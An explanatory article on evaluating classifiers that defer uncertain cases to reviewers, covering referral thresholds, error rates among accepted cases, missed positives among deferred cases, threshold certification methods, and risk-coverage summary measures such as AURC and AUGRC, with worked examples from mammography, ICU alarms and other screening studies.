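# Evaluating Classifiers That Refer Uncertain Cases: Errors Among Accepted Cases and Missed Positives Among Deferred Ones

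## How a classifier with a referral threshold works

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, called positive and negative. A case is positive if it contains what the classifier is meant to detect, such as a cancer on a mammogram, a fraudulent payment, or an attack hidden in a message to a chatbot. Many classifiers in medicine and security label only the cases where a label looks safe and refer the rest to a reviewer, either a person or a stronger and more expensive model.

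Dividing the work this way saves effort because most cases are easy, but it makes it harder to say how often the classifier is wrong. The error rate on the cases it kept can be very low even when many of the positives, and most of the cases it would have got wrong, are among those it referred.

### Labels, errors and two kinds of threshold

Comparing the classifier's label with the truth gives four possible results. A true positive is a positive case labeled positive, and a true negative is a negative case labeled negative. A false negative, or miss, is a positive case labeled negative. A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative case labeled positive.

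Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive. Statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes, while the chance that a given label is correct changes with prevalence. The plain error rate also changes with prevalence, and it can make a useless classifier look good. If 5% of cases are positive, a program that labels everything negative has an error rate of only 5%, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

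Most classifiers first produce a number, often the probability that the case is positive. The label is positive if that number is at or above a decision threshold and negative if it is below. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) uses a model that estimates from a CT scan the chance that a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a patient whose estimated risk is 0.3 gets a negative label. If the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 0.3 do develop cancer, the negative label is wrong for those 30. Lowering the decision threshold to 0.25 would make the label positive for all 100 and wrong for the other 70. Moving the decision threshold trades misses against false alarms but does not make the patient's case any less uncertain.

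A referral threshold determines whether the classifier's label stands or the case goes to a reviewer. It applies to a confidence score, which ranks cases from most to least certain. One simple confidence score is the estimated probability that the label is right. At a decision threshold of 0.5, patients with estimated risks of 0.02 and 0.3 are both labeled negative, with confidence scores of 0.98 and 0.7. Under a referral threshold of 0.9, the first patient is an accepted case, whose label stands, and the second is a deferred case, which a reviewer decides.

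This single referral threshold corresponds to two cutoffs on the original probability scale. The classifier clears every case below 0.1, flags every case above 0.9 and defers the rest. Muric and Minton (2026) write the rule directly as a lower and an upper cutoff in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. The two cutoffs need not be equally far from 0.5, and developers often choose them separately.

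In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) applied both designs to the same neural network, which gives each mammography exam a malignancy score between 0 and 1. In standalone mode, they used one threshold to classify every exam as normal or suspicious. In what they call decision referral, they used two thresholds. Exams below the lower threshold counted as normal, exams above the upper one counted as suspicious, and the radiologist's reading decided the rest.

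In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed a system of this kind through 461,818 exams at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged 262,055 exams as normal and rated 7,099 as highly suspicious, which left 192,664 with no confident prediction. Radiologists still read every exam, so the tags were only advisory. Screening found 2,881 cancers, 45 of them in exams tagged normal. If the tags had been final, those 45 would have been false negatives among accepted cases. The true number could be higher, because the count covers only cancers that the screening detected.

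A classifier can defer cases for reasons other than low confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases close to the border between classes, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. A confidence threshold is meant to defer ambiguous cases, but it can accept novel ones, since a classifier may give them high scores.

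Some systems therefore combine several signals. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. A separate layer defers a note if confidence is low, the text does not support the proposed category, or the note's language raises the risk of error. One of the six categories is "Unknown", for notes with too little evidence, and this layer can accept or defer that label like any other.

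How well a classifier's confidence score identifies its likely errors matters separately from how accurate its labels are. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76% with human help, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while the second needed only 29.6%. Presumably the second system's wrong answers were more often among the cases the referral rule selected.

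### The running example

The calculations from here on use one invented example. A classifier receives 10,000 cases, of which 500 are positive, so prevalence is 5%. It accepts 8,000 and defers 2,000. For the deferred cases, the table also gives the forced prediction, which is the label the classifier would have assigned if it could not defer. In practice, an evaluator knows these numbers only if the system records its forced predictions and someone later determines the true label of every case.

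| Outcome | Positive cases | Negative cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (accepted, negative label) | 20 false negatives | 7,480 true negatives | 7,500 |
| Flag (accepted, positive label) | 300 true positives | 200 false positives | 500 |
| Defer | 180 | 1,820 | 2,000 |
| – of these, forced prediction negative | 100 | 1,540 | 1,640 |
| – of these, forced prediction positive | 80 | 280 | 360 |
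| All cases | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of all cases that the classifier accepts, here 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%. The accepted-case error rate is the share of accepted cases that the classifier gets wrong, here (20 + 200) / 8,000 = 2.75%.

If the classifier could not defer, its forced predictions on the deferred cases would add 100 misses and 280 false alarms to the 220 errors among accepted cases. The error rate at full coverage is therefore 600 / 10,000 = 6%, with a sensitivity of 380 / 500 = 76% and a specificity of 9,020 / 9,500 = 94.9%. By error rate alone, this is worse than the program that labels everything negative, which has an error rate of 5% but detects no positive cases.

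The error rate falls from 6% to 2.75% because the referral threshold sends 380 of the 600 misclassified cases to a reviewer, not because it corrects any labels. A good confidence score should concentrate errors among the deferred cases, and here the forced predictions are wrong on 19% of them, about seven times the rate among the accepted ones. Positives are also more common in the deferred set, at 9% against 4%. This is realistic, since *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports that every deferral strategy tested on chest X-rays deferred the rarer class disproportionately often.

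Published results sometimes allow the same calculation. The orthopaedic system of Ali and colleagues accepted 72.3% of 5,000 held-out notes and classified 84.4% of those correctly. When it had to accept every note, its accuracy was 71.5%, which means that its predictions on the deferred notes were only about 38% accurate. Those notes accounted for roughly 60% of its errors across the full set, close to the 63% in the invented example.

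### Where the reject option comes from

In a 1957 paper on machine recognition of printed characters, C. K. Chow proposed letting a classifier decline a case. VisionBib's annotated bibliography, *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, lists that paper as the first to introduce rejection in classification. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rejection rule and derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection.

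*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the rule in terms of two costs, one for a wrong label and a fixed one for a referral. The system should refer a case when the expected cost of even the best label exceeds the cost of referring it. If any wrong label costs 1 and a referral costs 0.1, the system should refer every case on which its best label has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This is the referral threshold of 0.9 used above for the lung-cancer patients.

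The vocabulary of coverage and risk owes much to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The function f gives a label to each case x, and the selection function g gives the probability of accepting x. With a fixed referral threshold, g(x) is simply 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a deferred one. Writing E for the average over all cases and ℓ for the loss from labelling a case f(X) when the truth is Y, they define

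coverage = E[g(X)]

risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this risk is the accepted-case error rate, which later papers call selective risk. In the running example, the numerator is 220 / 10,000 = 0.022, and dividing by a coverage of 0.8 gives 0.0275.

The two quantities should be considered together because either is easy to perfect alone. A classifier that defers everything makes no errors on accepted cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage is possible if the risk must be zero, in an idealised setting where some rule among the candidates classifies every case correctly. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data and accepts a new case only if all those rules agree on its label, so it uses no confidence threshold. Coverage is guaranteed to approach 100% as the training data grow if the list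 of candidates is finite, but there is in general no coverage guarantee for an infinite list. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution of cases on which any zero-risk method must reject everything.

In the formula for risk, g(X) is zero for every deferred case, so the label f would have given that case does not affect the sum. Franc and colleagues note, in a remark about optimal classifiers, that predictions in the rejected region can therefore be arbitrary. In the running example, the accepted-case error rate would stay at 2.75% whether all 2,000 forced predictions were wrong or all were right. The error rate at full coverage would be 22.2% if they were all wrong and 2.2% if they were all right.

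### Three meanings of a hidden false negative

People who warn that the deferred set may contain false negatives can mean any of three things, and each requires a different count.

A would-be miss is a positive case that the classifier labels negative, or would have labeled negative if it hadn't deferred the case. The example contains 120 of them. Twenty are in the accepted set and are already actual misses. The other 100 are in the deferred set. These are errors the classifier would make on its own, and a reviewer may catch all of them before they harm a patient or customer. They still matter to anyone who plans to reduce reviewing by lowering the referral threshold, because each one that moves to the accepted set becomes an actual miss.

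A reviewer's miss is a deferred positive that the reviewer labels negative. It is a false negative of the whole system, and the number of such misses depends on the reviewer. In the example, there could be anywhere from 0 to 180, so the classifier and reviewer together would miss between 20 and 200 of the 500 positives. Reviewers' misses are not necessarily would-be misses. The classifier would have correctly flagged 80 of the deferred positives, and if the reviewer labels one of those negative, deferral has caused a miss that the classifier alone would have avoided.

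Some evaluations assume that no positives are missed among deferred cases. Muric and Minton, for example, assume a perfect reviewer, so the expected number of false negatives in the review zone is zero. That assumption is optimistic, at least for mammography. In the external test data of Leibig and colleagues, a single radiologist working without the software found 87.2% of the cancers that screening with two readers had detected, though that figure covers all exams, not just the referred ones.

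The remaining possibility is that nobody reviews a deferred positive in time, or at all, because reviewers have limited hours. If the reviewers in the example could handle only 1,500 of the 2,000 deferred cases and took them in random order, the 500 left over would contain about 45 positives. A count of wrong labels would leave out these 45 because they have no final label.

The harm from the delay depends on what happens to a case while it waits. A suspicious payment does little damage if the bank holds it until someone has reviewed it. If the bank lets the payment through in the meantime, the result is the same as if the classifier had cleared it. To count such cases, an evaluator has to set a deadline and count any positive still unreviewed by then as a miss.

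## Setting the threshold and measuring error on accepted cases

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Chow's rule refers a case when labeling it has a higher expected loss than referring it. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of d, a label with probability e of being wrong has an expected loss of e, so the rule refers the case when e is greater than d. Choosing the smaller expected loss on every case minimizes the expected total. With two classes, the more probable label is wrong at most half the time, so referral never reduces the expected loss if d is 0.5 or more.

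The same comparison works when the two kinds of error have different losses. Suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, and let p be the probability that the case is positive. The average loss is then 100p for clearing the case and 1 − p for flagging it.

Clear if 100p < 0.5, which means p < 0.5%.

Flag if 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 50%.

Defer anything in between.

A case with a 3% chance of being positive costs 3 on average to clear, 0.97 to flag and 0.5 to review, so the classifier should defer it. A referral threshold of 0.9 on the probability of being right would instead accept the negative label, which is right 97% of the time. The same threshold would defer a case with a 60% chance of being positive, but flagging that case costs only 0.4 on average, less than review, so the positive label should stand. When costs are unequal, the classifier should rank cases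 by the expected cost of the best label rather than by the chance that the label is right.

If the classifier could not defer, it would do best to flag every case whose probability of being positive is above about 1%. At that threshold, clearing and flagging both have an expected loss of about 0.99, which is the highest loss the better of the two labels can have. Deferring a case would therefore never be worthwhile if the loss from review were greater than that.

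The calculation assumes a perfect reviewer. The 0.5 accounts only for the reviewer's time, and a later section adds reviewer errors. The calculation also relies on accurate probabilities near the lower cutoff, which are hard to check. Among 1,000 cases with an estimated risk of 0.5%, about five should be positive, which is barely enough data to distinguish a true risk of 0.5% from one of 1%.

### Fixing an error rate or a coverage instead

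Often nobody can put a figure on the costs of errors and deferrals. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of setting a price on disengaging a car's autopilot. A developer can instead fix a target error rate and accept as many cases as it allows, or fix a target coverage and minimize the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) uses a bank as its example. A bank with enough staff to examine a fifth of its loan applications needs a coverage of 80%. If the bank has instead decided how many mistakes it can tolerate, it can use the resulting coverage to work out how many staff to hire.

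Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below some cutoff and defers those above it. In the running example, a target coverage of 80% and a target error rate of 2.75% give the same referral threshold.

A referral cost of 0.0275 would rule out any accepted case with more than a 2.75% chance of error, whereas a target error rate of 2.75% limits only the average, so easy cases can make up for hard ones. The 8,000 accepted cases could consist of 7,000 with a 1% chance of error and 1,000 with a 15% chance, which would average 2.75%. Someone who would be alarmed by a 15% chance of error in an unreviewed case should set a referral cost, or at least look at the cases just above the threshold.

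The target can also be ranking quality instead of an error rate. Lenders often judge a credit model by how well it ranks applicants, so Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, choose a lower and an upper score cutoff that improve the ranking among applicants the model doesn't defer, at a given coverage.

### The same errors over different denominators

At its current threshold, the classifier in the running example makes 220 errors on accepted cases, of which 20 are misses and 200 are false alarms. An evaluator can divide these counts by several totals.

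| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted-case error rate | 220 / 8,000 | 2.75% | If the classifier's label stands, how likely is it to be wrong? |
| Generalised risk | 220 / 10,000 | 2.2% | What share of all incoming cases get a wrong label that nobody reviews? |
| Accepted-case sensitivity | 300 / 320 | 93.75% | What share of the accepted positives does the classifier flag? |
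| Positives cleared | 20 / 500 | 4% | What share of all positives does the classifier clear without review? |
| Positives among cleared cases | 20 / 7,500 | 0.27% | If the classifier clears a case, how likely is it to be positive? |

Generalised risk is the accepted-case error rate multiplied by coverage, here 2.75% × 0.8 = 2.2%. It is the share of all cases that are silent errors, meaning wrong labels that nobody will look at again. Deferring more cases can never increase generalised risk, but it can increase the accepted-case error rate. If the classifier deferred another 1,000 cases and only 10 of them were errors, 210 errors would remain among 7,000 accepted cases. The accepted-case error rate would rise to 3%, while generalised risk would fall to 2.1%.

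Generalised risk has the opposite weakness, because deferring more cases can lower it even when they are chosen at random. A classifier that sent a random half of its accepted cases to a reviewer would halve its generalised risk to about 1.1%, but its error rate on accepted cases would stay at about 2.75%.

Neither figure says much about misses when positives are rare. Only 320 of the 8,000 accepted cases, or 4%, are positive. The classifier misses 6.25% of these and raises false alarms on about 2.6% of the rest, so

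accepted-case error rate = 0.04 × 6.25% + 0.96 × 2.6% ≈ 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75%.

Misses contribute only 0.25 percentage points to the 2.75% error rate on accepted cases. If all 220 errors were misses, the error rate would be the same, but sensitivity on accepted cases would be 31%.

Syed and Yasaei (2026) report a similar result in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, a study of bedside alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a heart rhythm that can be fatal. About 71% of the alarms in their dataset were false. Their system retains, suppresses or defers each alarm, and they limited the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine. With a limit of 5%, the system suppressed 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 2.4%, counted over repeated runs. With a limit of 10%, it suppressed 690, or 16%, even though only 6.8% of the suppressed alarms were genuine, well within the limit. Syed and Yasaei base their claims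 on the 5% setting because, they note, a clinician would ask what share of genuine alarms was lost.

### What a sample shows about one threshold

All these figures come from a finite sample, so the true rates could be worse. If the evaluator fixed the threshold in advance, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound gives an upper limit on the true error rate. This limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain that few errors or fewer only 5% of the time, or whatever failure probability the evaluator chooses. With 20 misses among 320 accepted positives, the observed miss rate is 6.25% and the 95% upper bound is about 9%.

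The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no misses. If the true miss rate is b, the chance of seeing none among n accepted positives is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier misses none of 320 accepted positives, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate on accepted positives is below about 1%, but we can't conclude that the rate is zero.

The n in this formula counts accepted positives, which are much scarcer than accepted cases. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 accepted cases from the running example and finds no errors. The accepted-case error rate is then below about 3%. But only about four of those cases would be positive, and no misses among four positives is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. (The 3/n shortcut is too crude for samples this small.) To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 accepted positives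 with no misses, which at a prevalence of 4% means finding the true labels of about 7,500 accepted cases.

### Choosing among many thresholds

The bound no longer holds if the evaluator tries many thresholds on a sample and keeps the one that looks best. Each observed error rate depends partly on chance, and this selection favours thresholds whose error rates happened to be low in that sample. The same data therefore give an overly optimistic estimate for the chosen threshold. Choosing a threshold on the test set biases the test result for this reason, even if nobody retrains the classifier.

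Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often a threshold that meets an error target on the sample used to choose it misses that target on new cases. In simulated data, they used 200 labeled cases to choose the threshold with the highest coverage and an observed error rate of at most 5%, then tested it on 5,000 new cases. The error rate on the new cases exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on a separate calibration sample, fix it, and test it once on data not used to choose it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but the threshold may still miss its target.

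Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), allows for luck when it chooses the threshold. It takes as input a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labeled cases, a target error rate and a failure probability δ. It works as follows.

1. Sort the labeled cases by confidence and take the middle one's score as the first candidate threshold.
2. Count the errors among the cases at or above that threshold and compute the binomial upper bound. In place of δ, use δ divided by the number of steps in the search.
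3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Halve the remaining range each time, and after about log₂ m steps return the last threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 cases, the search takes 13 steps. Each bound has a chance of at most δ/13 of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. Halving keeps the number of thresholds small, so each bound needs only a small correction for the search.

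Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers with δ set to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network mislabeled about 6.5% of images when it had to label all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, SGR accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the network mislabeled 0.92% of those. On the much harder ImageNet, SGR accepted 59% of the images with an error rate below 2%, counting a prediction as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

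Pugnana and colleagues tested SGR more broadly, on 44 datasets with 16 ways of building a classifier that can defer. They set the targets relative to the error rate of always predicting the most common class. In the running example that rate is 5%, so their targets would run from 5% down to 0.5%. SGR met the looser targets comfortably. At the strictest target, the average error rate ranged from 0.32 to 2.97 times the target, depending on the method, and they conclude that SGR often fails when users need strong guarantees. These results don't necessarily contradict the theorem, which applies to the bound that SGR returns. If no threshold in the search meets the target, that bound is above the target, and a user who doesn't check it may deploy the returned threshold anyway.

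In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) choose the threshold using a series of hypothesis tests. The developer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, then tries to reject, for each one, the hypothesis that the error rate on accepted cases is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 15%, and at one threshold the classifier accepts 1,000 calibration images and mislabels 120. If the true error rate were 15%, a sample of that size would contain 120 or fewer errors only about 0.4% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and a small p-value is evidence that the threshold keeps the error rate within the limit.

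The developer must then correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the failure probability by the number of candidates. With a failure probability of 10% and 1,001 candidates, each p-value must be below about 0.01%, so the threshold in the example would fail. Fixed sequence testing avoids this division by testing the candidates in an order chosen in advance, usually from the most cautious threshold to the least, and stopping at the first failure. The example threshold would pass at the full 10% if every earlier one had passed. Any threshold that passes is safe to use, so the developer can pick the one with the highest coverage.

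In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used these settings: a 15% limit, a 10% failure probability, and thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. They calibrated on 5,000 images, checked the result on another 45,000, and repeated this for 100 random splits. A 10% failure probability means that up to about 10 calibration samples in 100 may produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 15%, not that 10% of accepted images may be wrong.

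The choice of bound and the number of candidate thresholds both affect how much a developer can certify. Zhou and Wang compared the binomial bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but looser. With 200 calibration cases, a 5% error limit and a 10% failure probability split over 200 thresholds, the binomial bound requires at least 149 accepted cases with no errors. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,520, which is more than the sample contains.

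Syed and Yasaei tested 885 combinations of cutoffs at the 5% limit. In the stricter version of their analysis, they chose a combination on one part of the data and certified it on another, and only 1 of 15 runs passed. When they used separate data to decide which combinations to test, 8 passed. Fixed sequence testing did not help, because it began with their most cautious cutoff, which suppressed no alarms. That left no cases to show the cutoff was safe, so testing stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues had avoided this problem by dropping thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted images.

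A weaker guarantee holds only on average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) presents a method meant to limit the probability that the next accepted case is wrong, averaged over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn. A particular sample can still produce a threshold whose error rate on accepted cases exceeds the limit.

### Limiting misses directly

A guarantee on the error rate among accepted cases does not limit the false-negative rate. In the running example, a program that labeled all 8,000 accepted cases negative would miss every positive among them and still meet a 5% target. Geifman and El-Yaniv left control of false-negative rates to future work, and several papers from 2026 address it.

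The most direct method sets the threshold from positive cases alone. In *OraRefer*, Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 714 patients for oral cancer and the disorders that can precede it, using smartphone photographs. They wanted a sensitivity of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Their method sorts the scores of calibration patients who have disease and uses the binomial distribution to choose one of the lowest as the threshold. With 61 such patients, the threshold is the third-lowest score, so only two patients fall below it, although 90% sensitivity in this group would allow six. With fewer than 29, no threshold can guarantee 90% sensitivity at that confidence level.

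The rule detected 95% of patients with disease, including 58 of the 61 with cancer, at a specificity of 61%. A threshold whose guarantee held only on average detected 90.6% at a specificity of 79.3%. The rule's specificity was lower because its guarantee had to hold with near-certainty despite the small sample.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a three-way version that compares each new patient separately with calibration patients who have disease and with those who do not. The classifier decides if the patient's score fits only one group, and otherwise a clinician decides. The classifier referred 29% of patients directly, sent 39% to a clinician and returned 32% to routine care. It returned 5.1% of the patients with disease to routine care, close to the intended average of 5%.

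Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, limit misses and false alarms separately and defer as few cases as possible. Their method learns one region that contains nearly all positives and another that contains nearly all negatives, and it defers cases that fall in both. On a set of 310 patients with normal or diseased spines, with both limits at 5%, their best version deferred 26% of test cases, compared with 35% for an earlier method. Its average error rates were 4.7% and 5.4%, the second slightly above the limit. Their theory allows the error rates to exceed the limits by a margin that shrinks as the training sample grows.

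Their miss rate divides by all positives, including deferred ones. In the running example it would be 20 / 500 = 4%, compared with 6.25% among accepted positives. A classifier can meet a limit on this rate by deferring its positives, and how many of them are missed then depends on the reviewers.

A guaranteed limit on errors can also look reassuring with one denominator but not with another. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) evaluates software that analyzes videos of gallbladder operations to confirm that the surgeon has exposed the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely. The certified rule limits false confirmations as a share of the videos in which the view was insufficient. Per 100 test videos, it gave 5 confirmations, of which 2.3 were false. That is about 3% of the insufficient videos but nearly half of the confirmations. Standard calibration gave 18 confirmations, of which 8.3 were false,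 so the certified rule reduced the number of false confirmations but did not make a given confirmation more likely to be correct. The researchers also tried to certify the share of confirmations that were false, but found no threshold that could guarantee even a 30% limit.

### When the cases change

Every guarantee above assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. A change in the population can affect one figure more than another. If prevalence in the running example doubled to 10%, while positives and negatives each looked the same as before, the classifier would still clear 4% of positives, but the share of cleared cases that are positive would rise from 0.27% to 0.56%. A limit on that share, like the one Syed and Yasaei used for alarms, could therefore fail while a limit on the miss rate still held.

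No limit is guaranteed to hold if the positives differ from those used for calibration. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases that differed in difficulty and in how common errors were. When they mixed all six into both calibration and test data, the certified rules exceeded their limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same rules exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials, although the intended failure probability was 10%.

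They found a similar pattern in a detector of AI-generated images, where the limit was 20%. Among accepted images, the rate of fakes passing as real was between 0% and 2% for two image generators, BigGAN and GLIDE, and between 23% and 30% for two others, Midjourney and VQDM. Averaging over all generators had obscured the high rates. In repeated trials, the detector always exceeded its limit when the test data contained all three of the generators whose images were hardest to detect, and never when the data contained at most one of them.

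Setting a threshold for each group and using the strictest one nearly eliminated the violations in the simulation, but at a limit of 10% it cut coverage from 62% to 2%. This method also offers no guarantee for a group absent from calibration, and confidence scores may not reveal cases from such a group. Pugnana and colleagues gave image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, which an ideal system would always defer. No method deferred them all on every dataset, and the best still accepted 22% of them on average.

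*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a protocol in which each hospital sets its risk limits before deployment. The hospital then sets the threshold using its own calibration cases, without searching them for the highest coverage that would pass certification. If certification fails, clinicians review every case until the system passes a new calibration.

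## Curves of error against coverage and their summary numbers

Each referral threshold gives one coverage and one error rate among accepted cases. Researchers who compare classifiers or confidence scores usually want a result that doesn't depend on one threshold, because users with different workloads will choose different ones. So they plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate among accepted cases at every coverage, and often summarize the curve with a single number, such as the area under it.

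### Building the curve

An evaluator needs a set of cases with known true labels, along with the classifier's label and confidence score for each.

1. Sort the n cases from most to least confident.
2. Accept only the first case. The error rate is 0% if its label is right and 100% if it is wrong.
3. Accept the next case, recompute the error rate among all the cases accepted so far, and continue until none are left.

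Let e_j be 1 if the label at rank j is wrong and 0 if it is right. After k cases, at a coverage of k/n, the error rate is

R_k = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k) / k.

Suppose classifier A labels 20 cases and gets three wrong, the ones ranked 1st, 19th and 20th. Its curve starts at 100%, falls to 50% after two cases, 10% after ten and 5.6% after 18, then climbs to 15% at full coverage. The left end of a curve is often this erratic, because each error rate there comes from only a few cases.

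The counts in the running example give two points on its curve, an error rate of 2.75% at 80% coverage and 6% at 100%. If the confidence score ranked every correct label above every wrong one, the curve would stay at zero until coverage reached 94%, then rise to 6% at full coverage. A score no better than chance would give a roughly flat curve at 6%, because a random selection of cases has the same error rate on average as the whole set.

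Tied scores leave the order of some cases undefined. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classifiers, averages the error rate over all possible orders of the tied cases so that the curve doesn't depend on the order in which the cases were stored.

### AURC and its variants

AURC is the average of the n error rates on the curve:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n.

Franc and colleagues interpret the area under the curve of error against coverage as an estimate of the expected error rate among accepted cases when the target coverage is chosen at random, with every level equally likely. For classifier A, the area is 0.188.

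AURC depends on how many errors a classifier makes as well as on where they rank. With an error rate of e at full coverage, a random ranking has an expected AURC of e. A perfect ranking of a large sample has an AURC of

e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e),

which is about 0.0018 when e is 6%. Excess AURC is the AURC minus this minimum. Normalised AURC divides that excess by the excess of a random ranking, so it is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses this version to compare confidence scores for identifying molecules.

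Another common measure, failure AUROC, does not depend on the number of errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. (The ordinary AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones.) Classifier A has 17 correct labels and three wrong ones, so there are 51 pairs of one correct and one wrong label. One wrong label has a higher score than all 17 correct labels, and the other two have lower scores than all 17. The order is therefore right in 34 of the 51 pairs, and failure AUROC is 0.67.

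Published areas are comparable only if they cover the same range of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) is an attempt to reproduce a study that predicted wrong answers from the uncertainty in a language model's reasoning steps. The original study did not document whether its AURC covered the whole curve or stopped at a coverage of 73.7%. It reported an AURC of 0.068 for a perfect ranking of 300 answers, 63% of them correct. By the formula above, the whole curve would give about 0.08 and the shortened curve about 0.01, so neither matches the reported value. The reproduction computed both areas, and for one combination of model and dataset, the original study's preferred signal came out ahead only on the shortened curve.

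### How much each error counts

An error at rank j affects every point on the curve from there on. It adds 1/j to the error rate after j cases, 1/(j + 1) after the next case, and so on up to 1/n. AURC averages the n points, so the error's total contribution is

(1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n).

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk, which divides the errors among accepted cases by all n cases. An error at rank j therefore adds the same 1/n to each of the n − j + 1 points from rank j on, and its contribution is

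(n − j + 1) / n².

With 20 cases, the contributions are as follows.

| Rank of the error | Contribution to AURC | Contribution to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.180 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.0475 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.0400 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.0275 |
| 15 | 0.017 | 0.0150 |
| 20 (least confident) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The top-ranked error counts 72 times as much as the last-ranked one under AURC and 20 times as much under AUGRC. Both areas penalise confident errors more than doubtful ones, but an error's contribution to AUGRC falls by the same amount at each rank, while its contribution to AURC falls steeply over the first few ranks. The difference is larger in large samples. With 10,000 cases, the top-ranked error counts almost ten times as much as the average over all ranks under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC.

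*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points on the generalised-risk curve with straight lines, which changes each error's contribution to (n − j + ½)/n². The change is tiny but the same for every error, so it can reverse a close comparison between classifiers that make different numbers of errors.

### The argument for AUGRC

The case against AURC comes mainly from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They consider the accepted-case error rate the right figure for a patient whose case the classifier has already accepted. But they argue that a comparison across all thresholds should consider generalised risk, which measures the risk to any incoming case before anyone knows whether the classifier will accept it. They also set five requirements for a summary number.

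1. It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its confidence ranking.
2. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It should judge a ranking by how far it is from the best order, as failure AUROC does by counting pairs.
4. It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
5. It should work with other measures of error than a simple right or wrong.

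Failure AUROC does not meet the first requirement. A classifier with 80% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90 ranks its errors better than one with 94% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.85, but it makes more than three times as many errors. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, does not meet the fourth because it can only be computed from probabilities. Traub and colleagues find that AURC meets neither the second nor the third.

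They illustrate this with three confidence scores that each rank 20 predictions. The second score has the same accuracy and failure AUROC as the first but a better AURC. The third has worse accuracy and a worse failure AUROC than the first, but its AURC is still better. Classifier A and two invented classifiers show the same pattern.

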